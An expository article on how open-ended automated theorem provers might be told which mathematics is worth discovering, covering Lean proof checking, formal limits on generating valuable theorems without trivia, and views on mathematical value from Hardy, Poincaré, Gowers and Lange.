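# Specifying what makes mathematics worth discovering for automated theorem provers

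## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves open

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. It dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history people have supplied the statements and programs have searched for ways to derive them from the axioms. A smaller line of work builds programs that choose for themselves what to define and prove. These programs need an account of which mathematics is worth having, in a form they can act on. Writing that account is partly a mathematical problem, but it is also an instance of a general problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

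### Definitions, proofs and Lean

A mathematical theory starts with axioms, which its users accept without proof, and rules for deriving further statements. A definition names a combination of existing notions, as "prime" names the whole numbers above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and themselves. A conjecture is a proposed statement that nobody has yet proved, and a theorem is a statement with a proof.

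Proofs in journals omit steps that a trained reader can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof reduces the argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. A program called a proof checker does this, accepting a formal proof exactly when every step follows from the rules.

Lean, the system of this kind that mathematicians use most, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, together with a checker for them. A very small Lean file might contain this:

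```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. In the second line, `odd 3` is the statement and everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof uses 1 as the value of k, and `rfl` (short for reflexivity) makes the checker compute both sides of 3 = 2·1 + 1 and confirm that they agree. Lean accepts this proof. If 4 replaces 3, Lean rejects the file, and it would reject any other attempt to prove `odd 4`, because 4 is not odd.

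Lean checks only that the definition is well formed, because a definition makes no claim that could be false. Someone could define the odd numbers whose decimal digits include a 7, name them, and prove theorems about them, and Lean would treat that definition the same way.

Hardly anyone works from the axioms up. Mathlib, the main shared library of formalised mathematics for Lean, provides results to build on. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts it at over two million lines of code, covering most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate school and selected research topics. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list more than 107,000 definitions and 220,000 theorems. People decided that these were worth including, since the checker confirms only that definitions are well formed and proofs are valid.

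### How far to trust an accepted proof

Users of Lean have to trust only a small core program, the kernel, which checks every proof, whether a person or an AI found it. The kernel rejects any proof whose steps do not follow, so a reckless search does no harm. But kernels can have bugs, and in August 2026 Lean's developers published a post-mortem on a soundness bug, which could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Users can guard against such bugs by exporting a proof and running it through an independent checker.

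A more ordinary difficulty is that the checker compares a proof with a formal statement, and somebody still has to judge whether that statement is the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to type the theorem into Lean lets a, b and c range over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The typed statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean compiles it because it is well formed. A prover could return a correct refutation of it, and the user would learn nothing about Fermat's equation.

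An expert spots that slip in seconds, but other slips are harder to find. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, the formal statement alone rested on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

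An accepted proof firmly establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions used. It doesn't establish that the statement matches what someone intended, though people can usually determine that with enough reading. Neither check shows whether the theorem was worth the effort.

### Provers, and provers that choose their own questions

A prover is a system that searches for proofs of given statements. In a typical current design, a language model proposes a proof or the next step of one, and the checker accepts it or returns an error. If there is an error, the model tries again. The search ends when the checker accepts a complete proof. The person who supplied the statement has already decided that it matters.

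An open-ended prover also chooses which definitions to make and which statements to try. The part that proposes unproved statements is called the conjecturer. Theory formation is the cycle of defining concepts, making conjectures about them, and proving or refuting those conjectures. The checker still checks proofs, but no person has decided beforehand that the question is worth asking.

For a long time this hardly mattered, because provers were too weak to overwhelm anyone with results. That changed quickly. Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces the path from a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. A swarm of Anthropic's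 agents took 11 days to formalise a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company could do the same in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reported.

When proofs are this easy to produce, reasons to want one more than another are scarce. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) observes that AI agents already produce ideas, conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, so "selection becomes the bottleneck". He also notes that the impressive recent successes came from pursuing fixed objectives within a more or less fixed framework of concepts. Mathematicians also change the framework by writing new definitions and asking new questions.

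### Correct and worthless

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, wrote a short script that generated the following identity and had a machine verify it:

$$\frac{\Gamma(1/2)^2}{\pi} + \left(2 + e^{i\pi}\right)\left(\varphi^2 - \varphi\right)\left(-2\,\zeta(0)\right) = \exp\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right)$$

It looks like a deep link between distant parts of mathematics. It comes apart one piece at a time:

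- The Gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and its value at ½ is the square root of π. Squaring that and dividing by π leaves 1.
- Euler's identity gives e^{iπ} = −1, so the first bracket is 1.
- The golden ratio φ satisfies φ² = φ + 1, so the second bracket is 1.
- The Riemann zeta function ζ takes the value −½ at 0, so the third bracket is 1.
- The infinite sum on the right, 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on, equals the natural logarithm of 2, and exp undoes the logarithm and leaves 2.

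The equation 1 + 1·1·1 = 2 uses standard notation, but its symbols serve no mathematical purpose. A proof checker would still accept it because it is true.

Trivia are statements that are correct but not worth recording, and anyone can produce more of them at will. Given ten ways of writing 1, a product of five of them can be written in 100,000 ways, each of which gives a correct identity. Similarly, the sums a + b = c, with a and b integers from 0 to 999, give a million theorems.

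The abundance of provable statements was clear from the start of the field. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) compares the program's methods with a much simpler procedure called the British Museum algorithm, named after the notion that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce every book in the museum. The algorithm starts with the axioms, applies every rule in every permitted way, adds the results to the list, and repeats. Any statement that has a proof eventually turns up, though usually not soon. If each statement gave rise to only ten new ones, twelve rounds from a single axiom would produce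 a trillion.

The British Museum algorithm is too slow for someone trying to prove a particular theorem, so Newell, Shaw and Simon looked for rules of thumb that would shorten the search. An open-ended prover has a worse problem, because it has no target. If a computer could run the algorithm to any depth in an instant, someone with a target theorem would find it in the output, but the open-ended prover would have an immense list in which the million sums and the fundamental theorem of calculus have the same status. More speed would lengthen this list without helping to sort it. Gangloff cites the 1957 paper to make this point, that a machine could enumerate everything true but mathematics was never meant to be that record.

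A formal proof of a good theorem may still have little value. The company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the team already working on a formalisation tried to clean up the generated code, found that this was more trouble than it was worth, and discarded it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think that Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value either. Nobody seriously doubted those theorems, so the formal versions could be valuable only for something beyond correctness, such as helping people to generalise a result or find better concepts. Their counterexample is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the written proof was mostly incomprehensible and it was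 the Lean version that persuaded people the result was right. The value of a formal proof as a certificate depends on how much doubt there was to remove.

### Saying what one wants

Value specification is the task of stating a goal in a form that a system can optimise while still achieving what was intended. The statement is often a reward, a number that a training program assigns to each of the system's attempts. Training then adjusts the system to earn higher rewards. Nobody knows how to compute "worth discovering" directly, so designers use a proxy, which is something they can compute that tends to go along with it. Exam marks are a proxy for knowing a subject, but when a school teaches to the test, marks can rise without students knowing the subject any better.

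Mathematicians have begun to use the word "misalignment" about their own field. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models can solve major outstanding problems, but objected that solving problems had only ever been a proxy for conceptual understanding.

For an open-ended prover, the proxy replaces interestingness, the degree to which a result or concept deserves attention according to some stated judge. A measure is a computable score used in its place. If the measure is the number of theorems proved, a system can score very well by proving arithmetic sums. A bonus for linking several famous constants would favour the identity from *Flood and Harvest*. Neither measure is a serious proposal, but Gangloff finds that most current systems do rely on a single measure,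 such as proof length divided by statement length, and that each has obvious counterexamples when used alone.

Mathematics makes it unusually easy to separate whether an AI's output is correct from whether it serves the right purpose, because a proof checker can settle correctness. When an AI assistant writes a bad summary of a medical trial, it can take an expert to tell whether the assistant misread the trial or read it correctly and served the wrong purpose. Li and colleagues sort the output of a system that generates mathematics into the false, the trivial and the valuable. A proof checker removes the false statements but cannot separate the trivial from the valuable. Li and colleagues prove within a formal model that the checker's answers carry no information about which valid statements are valuable.

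Another possible explanation for a disappointing prover is that it attempted the right theorems but was too weak to prove them. That kind of failure usually leaves many abandoned attempts at good conjectures, whereas a long run of proved trivia suggests that the specification is at fault. Weakness also becomes a less plausible explanation as provers improve.

A specification for such a system has to cover at least four decisions, which do not all rely on the same evidence. One is which conjectures to try. At that point the prover has only the statement of each conjecture, so it cannot yet use a measure that depends on the length of the proof.

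The system must also decide which definitions to keep. This choice comes before the choice of conjectures, because the available definitions determine which conjectures the system can state concisely. For example, keeping a definition of numbers that contain the digit 7 would introduce many conjectures about those numbers.

The prover must then select which of its results to report. Each result now has a proof, so a measure can take account of the proof's length and what it uses. A dull theorem in a report wastes a reader's time, whereas one kept in the prover's own files only wastes some storage. A lemma can be worth keeping for later proofs but not worth reporting.

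Last, the prover needs a rule for when to stop. A prover with a given statement stops when the checker accepts a proof, but a theory has no final theorem, so an open-ended prover needs a rule for leaving an area that no longer yields interesting results. It also needs a rule for abandoning single conjectures, because a rejected proof doesn't rule out another one, and some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. For example, the standard axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so a prover without such a rule would search forever for a proof or refutation.

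## What can be proved about generating valuable theorems

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li and colleagues ask what a system can guarantee when it has a perfect proof checker but isn't told which theorems are valuable. They leave value undefined and model the valuable statements as an unknown set from which the system receives examples. They prove limits on how much of the rest of the set the system can find and on how much trivia it must produce along the way.

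### Learning from examples alone

The model derives from a game that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A language here is any set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a list of candidates that both players know, then reads out its members one by one in any order. The learner must eventually name the language and never change the answer again.

Gold showed that no learner can do this for some very simple lists. Suppose the candidates are the set of all even numbers and, for every cut-off n, the even numbers without the multiples of 4 above n. After any finite run of examples, some cut-off lies beyond all of them, so a smaller candidate still fits. A learner that settles on "all even numbers" may therefore be wrong, and no later example will reveal the mistake, because examples of members cannot rule out a candidate that contains the whole correct set. A learner that never settles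 on "all even numbers" fails when that is the right answer. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a learner can succeed if and only if every candidate has a finite set of members that no smaller candidate on the list contains in full.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, dropped Gold's requirement that the learner name the language. Their generator only has to produce new members of the language and make no mistakes after some finite time. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, including lists on which Gold's learner fails. But a generator can succeed while covering very little of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives the example of a generator for the positive whole numbers that outputs only new powers of 10, so it never makes a mistake but misses almost all of the numbers.

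### Valid, valuable and recorded

Li and colleagues adapt this game to mathematics by nesting three sets:

- F, the formal language, contains every string that the checker accepts. A string is best read as a statement together with its proof, since a checker can decide those.
- H is the valuable part of F. The generator has a list of candidates for H but doesn't know which one is right.
- C, the literature, is the part of H that people write down sooner or later. It makes up a fraction α of H, and the rest of H never appears in it.

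In each round the adversary adds one statement from C to the record. The generator, which stands for an open-ended prover, can put any finite number of strings to the checker, and then outputs one statement that is not yet on the record. The output is false if it lies outside F, trivial if it lies in F but not in H, and valuable if it lies in H. ("False" here includes statements that the axioms don't settle.)

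The score is coverage, the share of H that the generator outputs at some point in an endless run. Since H is infinite, a share needs an ordering. Li and colleagues fix an order for all statements and define coverage as

$$c = \liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap H_N|}{N}$$

where O is the set of everything the generator ever outputs and H_N is the set of the first N statements in H. A coverage of 0.8 means that the generator eventually outputs at least about 80% of every long initial stretch of H.

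### What the checker contributes

For the first two theorems, the generator outputs a set of statements in each round. The most ambitious goal is for this set to become exactly the valuable statements not yet on the record. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, had studied this goal without a checker. They found that, for a broad class of generators that includes today's language models, it is achievable only for lists on which Gold's learner succeeds. Later work removed the restriction to that class.

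Li and colleagues prove that a perfect checker doesn't relax this condition for candidates inside the same F. Let F be all the whole numbers, and let the two candidates for H be the even numbers and the numbers ending in 4 or 8. The checker accepts 6 whichever candidate is correct, even though 6 belongs only to the first, and its answers for all other numbers are also the same in both cases. A fixed table of answers, written in advance, could therefore replace the checker, and the older impossibility theorem already covers generators without a checker. If the generator is also unsure about F, the checker helps it identify the correct F but provides no further help after that.

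The checker does make a weaker goal achievable, in which the output set must contain every unrecorded valuable statement and nothing false, but may contain trivia. The generator can output all of F except what is on the record, which is the British Museum algorithm carried to completion.

Without a checker, even this can be impossible. Li and colleagues' counterexample works like the list of cut-offs above, except that each candidate has its own F, which makes the multiples of 4 above the cut-off false, not just worthless. The output set has to include all but finitely many of those multiples to cover "all even numbers", but it has to leave out infinitely many of them to avoid falsehoods under a smaller candidate. No set can do both, and the adversary can force this conflict repeatedly. A checker resolves it by rejecting the false multiples. But when several candidates share one F, the generator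 still has to output statements outside H to be sure of covering H, and the checker only ensures that these extra statements are trivial instead of false.

### The race for the even numbers

Outputting all of F produces an enormous amount of trivia, so Li and colleagues go on to ask how little would do. Here the generator goes back to one statement per round, and F is again all the whole numbers. With α = 0.4, their construction gives exactly the two candidates above:

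- Narrow: only numbers ending in 4 or 8 are valuable.
- Wide: all even numbers are valuable.

The literature lists only the even numbers ending in 4 or 8 (4, 8, 14, 18 and so on), which are two in every five even numbers. If the narrow candidate is right, the literature will eventually contain everything valuable. If the wide one is right, it will always omit 60% of what is valuable, the even numbers ending in 0, 2 or 6.

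The adversary chooses the order of the literature to leave the generator as little as possible. In almost every round, it adds the smallest number ending in 4 or 8 that neither player has used. The table shows nine rounds against the best generator that Li and colleagues found.

| Round | Literature adds | Generator outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 |
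| 5 | 28 | 34 |
| 6 | 38 | 44 |
| 7 | 48 | 54 |
| 8 | 24 | 58 |
| 9 | 64 | 6 |

In rounds 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, the adversary adds to the literature a number that the generator has already found, because under the narrow candidate the literature must eventually list every valuable number. Only 18 of the first million rounds are of this kind, so they hardly affect the race.

Each side takes about one number per round, so even a generator that knew H could not be first to more than half of the numbers ending in 4 or 8. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) proved in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* that a generator can always reach this level. For every countable list of candidates, one algorithm eventually stops making mistakes and covers at least α/2 of the target.

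Suppose that a generator produces only finitely many trivia whichever candidate is right. In the narrow case, numbers ending in 0, 2 or 6 are trivia, so it outputs only finitely many of them. Its outputs depend only on the literature and the checker, and the literature is identical in the wide case, so it outputs the same numbers there and misses nearly all of the unrecorded 60%. That leaves half of the recorded 40%, a coverage of 0.2. In general the limit is α/2.

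Even that 0.2 is less than it seems, because all but finitely many of the numbers in it end in 4 or 8 and would eventually have appeared in the literature anyway. A generator with finitely many trivia produces some results before people do, but adds almost nothing that people would never have recorded.

The generator in the table does better by sweeping in the square-numbered rounds (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), which means outputting the smallest even number nobody has used. Only finitely many even numbers lie below any given one, so the sweeps eventually reach every number that the literature omits. In the wide case, the generator covers all of the unrecorded 60% and half of the recorded 40%, for a coverage of 0.8. The general figure is 1 − α/2. No generator can guarantee more, because the race limits it to half of the recorded part.

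In the narrow case, the sweeps produce endless trivia, but increasingly rarely, with 1,000 in the first million rounds, or 0.1% of the output. In the wide case, they produce none. The endless trivia that Li and colleagues call necessary therefore result from not knowing which case holds, and they occur only when the literature was going to be complete anyway.

The guarantee stays at 0.2 for any fixed allowance for trivia and rises to 0.8 if the allowance keeps growing, however slowly, with no values in between.

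### What the limit hides

These guarantees concern infinite runs, and the waiting times can be absurdly long. Li and colleagues simulated the case α = 1/3, where the theory predicts a coverage of about 0.833. The generator reached 0.832 over the first 10,000 even numbers after 45 million rounds. The literature omits about 6,667 of those numbers, and each needs its own sweep. Sweeps happen only in square-numbered rounds, so the 6,667th comes at about round 44 million. A generator that swept in every tenth round would need only about 67,000 rounds, but up to a tenth of its output could be trivia. If it swept only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the hundredth missing number would arrive after roughly 10³⁰ rounds. The theorem holds whatever the rate of trivia, but that rate would matter a great deal to anyone running a prover. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, object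 to guarantees in the limit more generally, because the time to success can depend arbitrarily on the target and on the order of the examples.

The adversary who writes the literature in this model is also unusually hostile. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes the framework as allowing arbitrary computation and assuming no probability distribution over the examples. This probably matters little for the first theorem, since Kalavasis and colleagues prove their impossibility result even when the examples are drawn at random. But the figures α/2 and 1 − α/2 do depend on the race, and Li and colleagues leave the random version open.

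They say the exact figures apply only to the family they constructed. For every countable list of candidates, a version of their sweeping generator covers at least the unrecorded part of H, but the matching upper limit does not hold for every list. If the literature eventually lists all the even numbers, for instance, the race limits every generator to 0.5. They also construct a family, within a model that equates value with compressibility, where a generator can find everything valuable without any trivia in the long run. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a list of candidates on which allowing errors, however many, does not increase breadth. The jump from 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore possible, but there is no reason to expect those proportions in real mathematics.

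Coverage is a crude measure. It depends on the chosen order of statements, and it counts every valuable statement equally. Any finite set makes up a zero share of an infinite one, so a generator could miss any particular million theorems and still have coverage of 0.8. A generator with high average coverage can also have large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists of candidates, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must omit almost everything in arbitrarily large stretches of the target.

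The model's biggest simplification is its treatment of value. A statement is either in H or not, and that never changes. The model therefore can't represent a lemma that is useful to the prover but too dull to report, or an old curiosity that a new definition makes important. It also treats everything in the literature as valuable, which few mathematicians would accept. In the even-number game, one dull paper on the number 6 would rule out the narrow candidate. If that candidate was right, the generator would from then on treat every even number as valuable, and most of its output would be trivia.

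### Examples of worthless theorems

All of these difficulties arise because positive examples never rule out a candidate that is too large, whereas negative examples do. Here a negative example is a correct statement labeled as not worth recording. If someone tells the generator that 6 is worthless, this rules out the wide candidate, and the sweeps can stop without producing more trivia. If someone tells it that 6 is valuable, this rules out the narrow candidate, and the sweeps produce no trivia.

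The checker can't supply this information, because it rejects only strings outside F, and no candidate contained any of those. Nobody else in the model supplies it either, since no reader ever responds when the generator outputs 0, 2 and 6. The endless trivia depend on this lack of feedback as much as on the missing definition of value, so a real prover whose users read even a small sample of its output is in a better position.

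How many negative examples a generator needs depends on the list of candidates. Li and colleagues write that a single one inside F would remove the obstacle "entirely", which is true of the even-number game but too strong in general. In the list of cut-offs, with all the whole numbers as F, learning that 7 is worthless rules out nothing, because 7 is worthless under every candidate. The theorem behind their remark, which Kalavasis and colleagues build on and credit to Gold, assumes much more. It requires that every string eventually be labelled as inside or outside the target. The learner can then always guess the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate mislabels some string, so it is ruled out once that string appears with its correct label. For mathematics, this would mean judging every correct statement, which the specification was supposed to make unnecessary.

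A few judgements can still help a lot if they concern statements on which the remaining candidates disagree, as they do about 6 but not about 7. The form of the judgement matters too. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that is told only that exactly one of two items belongs to the target, not which one. If the candidates are two sets with no members in common, the adversary can always pair a member of one with a member of the other, and the learner never finds out which set is right. A single positive example would settle the question. A judgement that one theorem is better than another at least identifies which of the two is better. Published mathematics contains many positive examples but hardly any explicit negative ones, which is a problem for systems that learn from human selections.

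### Li and colleagues' advice to builders

Li and colleagues also offer advice to people who build provers. They say that a system that certifies 100,000 statements a day, almost all of them shallow, isn't necessarily faulty. To reach valuable mathematics outside the literature, a system should aim to make trivia a negligible share of its output, not to eliminate it. They recommend keeping an archive of everything the system explores and a separate selection from it for readers. They warn that a richer logic or a larger library won't help with selection, which has to be learned from examples of value. In their view, a system that never outputs anything false has met only half the goal.

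Separating the archive from the selection is sensible, but selecting the valuable statements remains the hard part. A filter that does this needs the same information about H that the generator lacked. If it lets through only finitely many trivia whichever candidate is right, the α/2 limit applies to the selection. The archive's guarantee is also easy to obtain, since the British Museum algorithm would eventually output every unrecorded valuable statement too.

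The sweeping generator wastes fewer outputs because it has a list of candidates. In most rounds it outputs numbers that are valuable under every remaining candidate, and in the sweeps it tries numbers that are valuable under at least one. It never outputs an odd number, because no candidate contains any. An open-ended prover could follow the same policy, but somebody would first have to write down the list of candidates, which the model takes as given.

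## Stating the goal: what mathematicians and philosophers value

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) ask whether a condition on logical structure alone, ignoring what the statements mean, could distinguish human mathematics from everything else that can be proved. They leave the question open, so for now a designer listing candidates for "valuable" has to start from what people say they value.

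Mathematicians have written about what makes mathematics valuable for more than a century, usually while answering other questions, such as how to choose a research problem or whether mathematics is worth a lifetime's work. To use one of their answers, a designer has to work out what a system would need to observe: the statement, the proof, how the result is later used, a reader's state of mind, or the world outside mathematics.

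Two statements make good test cases. Both come from *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), in which the number theorist G. H. Hardy defended pure mathematics as a creative art:

- **Euclid's theorem:** there are infinitely many primes.
- **The reversal fact:** 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals, leaving aside palindromes and numbers ending in 0. (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089.)

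Euclid's argument is short. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list must lack at least one prime. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, both primes missing from the list. Anyone can prove the reversal fact without any ideas, by trying every four-digit number. Hardy ranked Euclid's theorem among the finest in mathematics and thought the reversal fact belonged in a puzzle column.

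### Connections between ideas

Hardy called the difference seriousness. A theorem is serious if it connects significant ideas, and an idea is significant if it links naturally to many other mathematical ideas. Primes are significant because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so a fact about how many primes there are bears on all of arithmetic. Reversing a number's digits has few links to other ideas, and the result depends on writing numbers in base ten.

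Hardy considered generality one mark of a significant idea. A general idea is used in proofs of many kinds, and a general theorem extends beyond the case that first suggested it. The Greek proof that √2 is irrational, for example, also works for √3 and √5 with small changes. He wanted generality only within limits, because a property that nearly everything has is rarely exciting. He also held that a theorem's consequences are only evidence of its seriousness, just as Shakespeare's influence on English is not what made him a great poet. On this view, a system that counts how often later proofs use a theorem is measuring evidence of the theorem's value rather than the value itself.

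The reversal fact is a weaker example of dullness than Hardy thought. He said that such facts have no significant generalisation, yet 10989 × 9 = 98901 and 109989 × 9 = 989901, and the pattern continues however many 9s one inserts in the middle. In 2014 the mathematician Neil Sloane published a study of these reversals in every base up to 100. Hardy could reply that none of this is *significant*, but he admitted that recognising significance takes years of familiarity with mathematical ideas. A program can count links between ideas in a library, but somebody would still have to decide which links matter.

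Henri Poincaré had reached a similar view in *Science and Method* (1908). He argued that anyone can combine mathematical objects in new ways, but almost all the combinations are worthless, so discovery consists largely of choosing among them. For him, the facts worth choosing reveal a kinship between things that people knew well but thought unrelated.

Poincaré's best example came from his own work on Fuchsian functions. These keep their values under a certain family of transformations, much as the sine function keeps its value when its input shifts by a full turn. While stepping onto an omnibus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He could then use the geometry to study the functions. He measured the importance of a fact by how much thinking it saves, and he thought a good name could save a great deal.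 Once mathematicians had the word "group", they could prove something about one group and know that it held for every other group of the same form.

It is easy, though, to combine distant subjects in a statement that shows no real kinship between them. The identity from *Flood and Harvest* brings together the Gamma function, the golden ratio and the zeta function, but nobody can use it to carry a result from one to another. Poincaré wrote that most combinations of distant subjects are sterile. He thought the rules for choosing well were too delicate to state and doubted, without offering proof, that any mechanical procedure could apply them. A score for linking distant fields also needs to check that the link is useful, and the evidence for that comes mostly from later use. The system would also need a record of which subjects people had thought were unrelated.

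### Depth

Hardy's other mark of a significant idea is depth, which he found harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with the whole numbers near the surface and irrational numbers below them. A theorem is deep if its proof needs ideas from lower layers. By this standard Euclid's theorem is very important but not very deep, since its proof uses nothing beyond divisibility. The prime number theorem, that there are roughly N/ln N primes below a large number N, is much deeper. Its statement concerns only whole numbers, but the proofs Hardy knew relied on the theory of functions of complex numbers.

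Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg later proved the prime number theorem without that theory. Davis (2015), in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, wonders whether their proof would have changed Hardy's mind. The case is awkward for Hardy because the theorem stayed the same while the layer it seemed to require changed. The intricacy of the new proof would not make the theorem deep by his standard, since he distinguished depth from difficulty and thought some theorems about whole-number solutions of equations were hard to prove but superficial. A system that applied his test to the one proof it had found would measure the depth of that proof, and would have to rule out any shallower proof before it could measure the depth of the theorem.

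Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, distinguishes two ways in which a theorem can rest on earlier work. Theorem A may use theorem B, which uses theorem C, where each is a substantial result. Or A may not depend logically on B, even though nobody would have found A without a general principle learned from the proof of B. Gowers argues that chains of principles can also be long, so subjects with short logical chains may be deeper than they look. A formal library records only logical dependence, so Lean can list every theorem that a proof uses, but not the theorems from which somebody learned how to find it.

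Philosophers have given depth a larger role. In *Defending the Axioms* (2011), Penelope Maddy asks what could justify adding an axiom to set theory when nobody can prove it from the others. In an early example, Ernst Zermelo defended the axiom of choice partly by listing theorems that mathematicians could not prove without it. Maddy argues that leading to deep mathematics is a proper reason to adopt an axiom, because she thinks depth is a fact about the mathematics and not just a preference. But her "depth" also covers importance and fruitfulness, and she explains it mainly through examples. A 2015 issue of *Philosophia Mathematica* devoted to depth includes Alasdair Urquhart's survey of what mathematicians have said makes a theorem or proof deep. Such examples could help to train or test a measure of depth, but they don't provide a definition that a program could compute.

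### What a proof teaches

The principles Gowers has in mind come from combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. He loosely divides pure mathematicians into theory-builders, who solve problems to understand mathematics, and problem-solvers, who seek that understanding so they can solve problems. The geometer Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder, argued that people produce far too much mathematics to remember, so the results that last are those they can organise and explain concisely. Gowers uses a theorem of Erdős to answer the objection that combinatorics seems to do badly by that standard because it looks like a collection of separate problems.

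Draw N points and join every pair with a line, coloured red or blue. Let R(k) be the smallest N for which every possible colouring contains k points whose connecting lines all have the same colour. For instance R(3) = 6: among any six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Erdős proved that R(k) is at least 2^{k/2} by colouring the lines at random. The average number of one-coloured sets of k points is then

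$$\binom{N}{k}\cdot 2^{\,1-k(k-1)/2}$$

where the first factor counts the sets of k points and the second is the probability that all the lines within one set match. If the average is below 1, at least one colouring must have no such set. With k = 10 and N = 32 there are 64,512,240 sets, each with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁴, so the average is about 0.000004. R(10) is therefore greater than 32, although the proof never exhibits a colouring that shows it.

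Gowers says that this result is famous because people learned a method from it, not because it was difficult, had many applications or settled an old question. The method is to choose an example at random when the best examples seem likely to be evenly spread out. Someone who knows this can solve other problems almost at once, such as finding exponentially many subsets of {1, …, n}, any two of which differ in at least n/3 elements.

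Gowers also spent months trying to improve the upper bound, which says that R(k) is at most 4^k. He thought that replacing 4 with a smaller number would almost certainly take a major new technique, though most mathematicians might call the problem a puzzle. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe replaced it using a new method. This suggests that the failure of known methods can be evidence that a problem is worth attempting, though it is weak evidence by itself, since many dull problems are hard too.

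This account is hard to apply because its principles are vague, and Gowers stresses that some have no precise form. A proof checker can't verify "try a random example", and searching a library won't show how often people have used it. A system would need to examine the proof and then find out whether people who learned it got better at solving other problems.

### Explanation and beauty

Some proofs show that a theorem is true without showing why. The philosopher Marc Lange, in *Because Without Cause* (2017), discusses an example from the number pad of a calculator, where the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Any six-digit number made by going along a row, column or diagonal and then back again, such as 147741, is a multiple of 37. One can prove this by dividing each of the 16 such numbers by 37, but that proof makes the result look like a coincidence.

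A different proof uses the fact that the three digits in any line go up or down in equal steps. If they are a, a + d and a + 2d, then the number is

$$111111a + 12210d = 1221\,(91a + 10d)$$

and 1221 is 33 × 37. All 16 numbers are multiples of 37 for the same reason. In Lange's account, a theorem has some striking feature, here something that all the cases share, and a proof explains the theorem if it derives that feature from a similar one in the setup. Lean would accept either proof.

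Lange accepts that what counts as striking depends on the reader. For someone who sees nothing remarkable in the multiples of 37, there is nothing to explain, and the proofs differ only in length. So a system that searched for explanations would need both the proof and some model of what its readers find striking.

Beauty is a more familiar value, and Hardy considered it the first test of mathematics. He admired Euclid's proof for its unexpected argument, its economy and the way its conclusion seems inevitable. He disliked proofs that work through many similar cases, which is how one would prove the reversal fact. Poincaré thought that a beautiful argument lets the mind take in the whole without losing the details. Since this also makes analogies easier to see, he concluded that the most beautiful combinations are the most useful.

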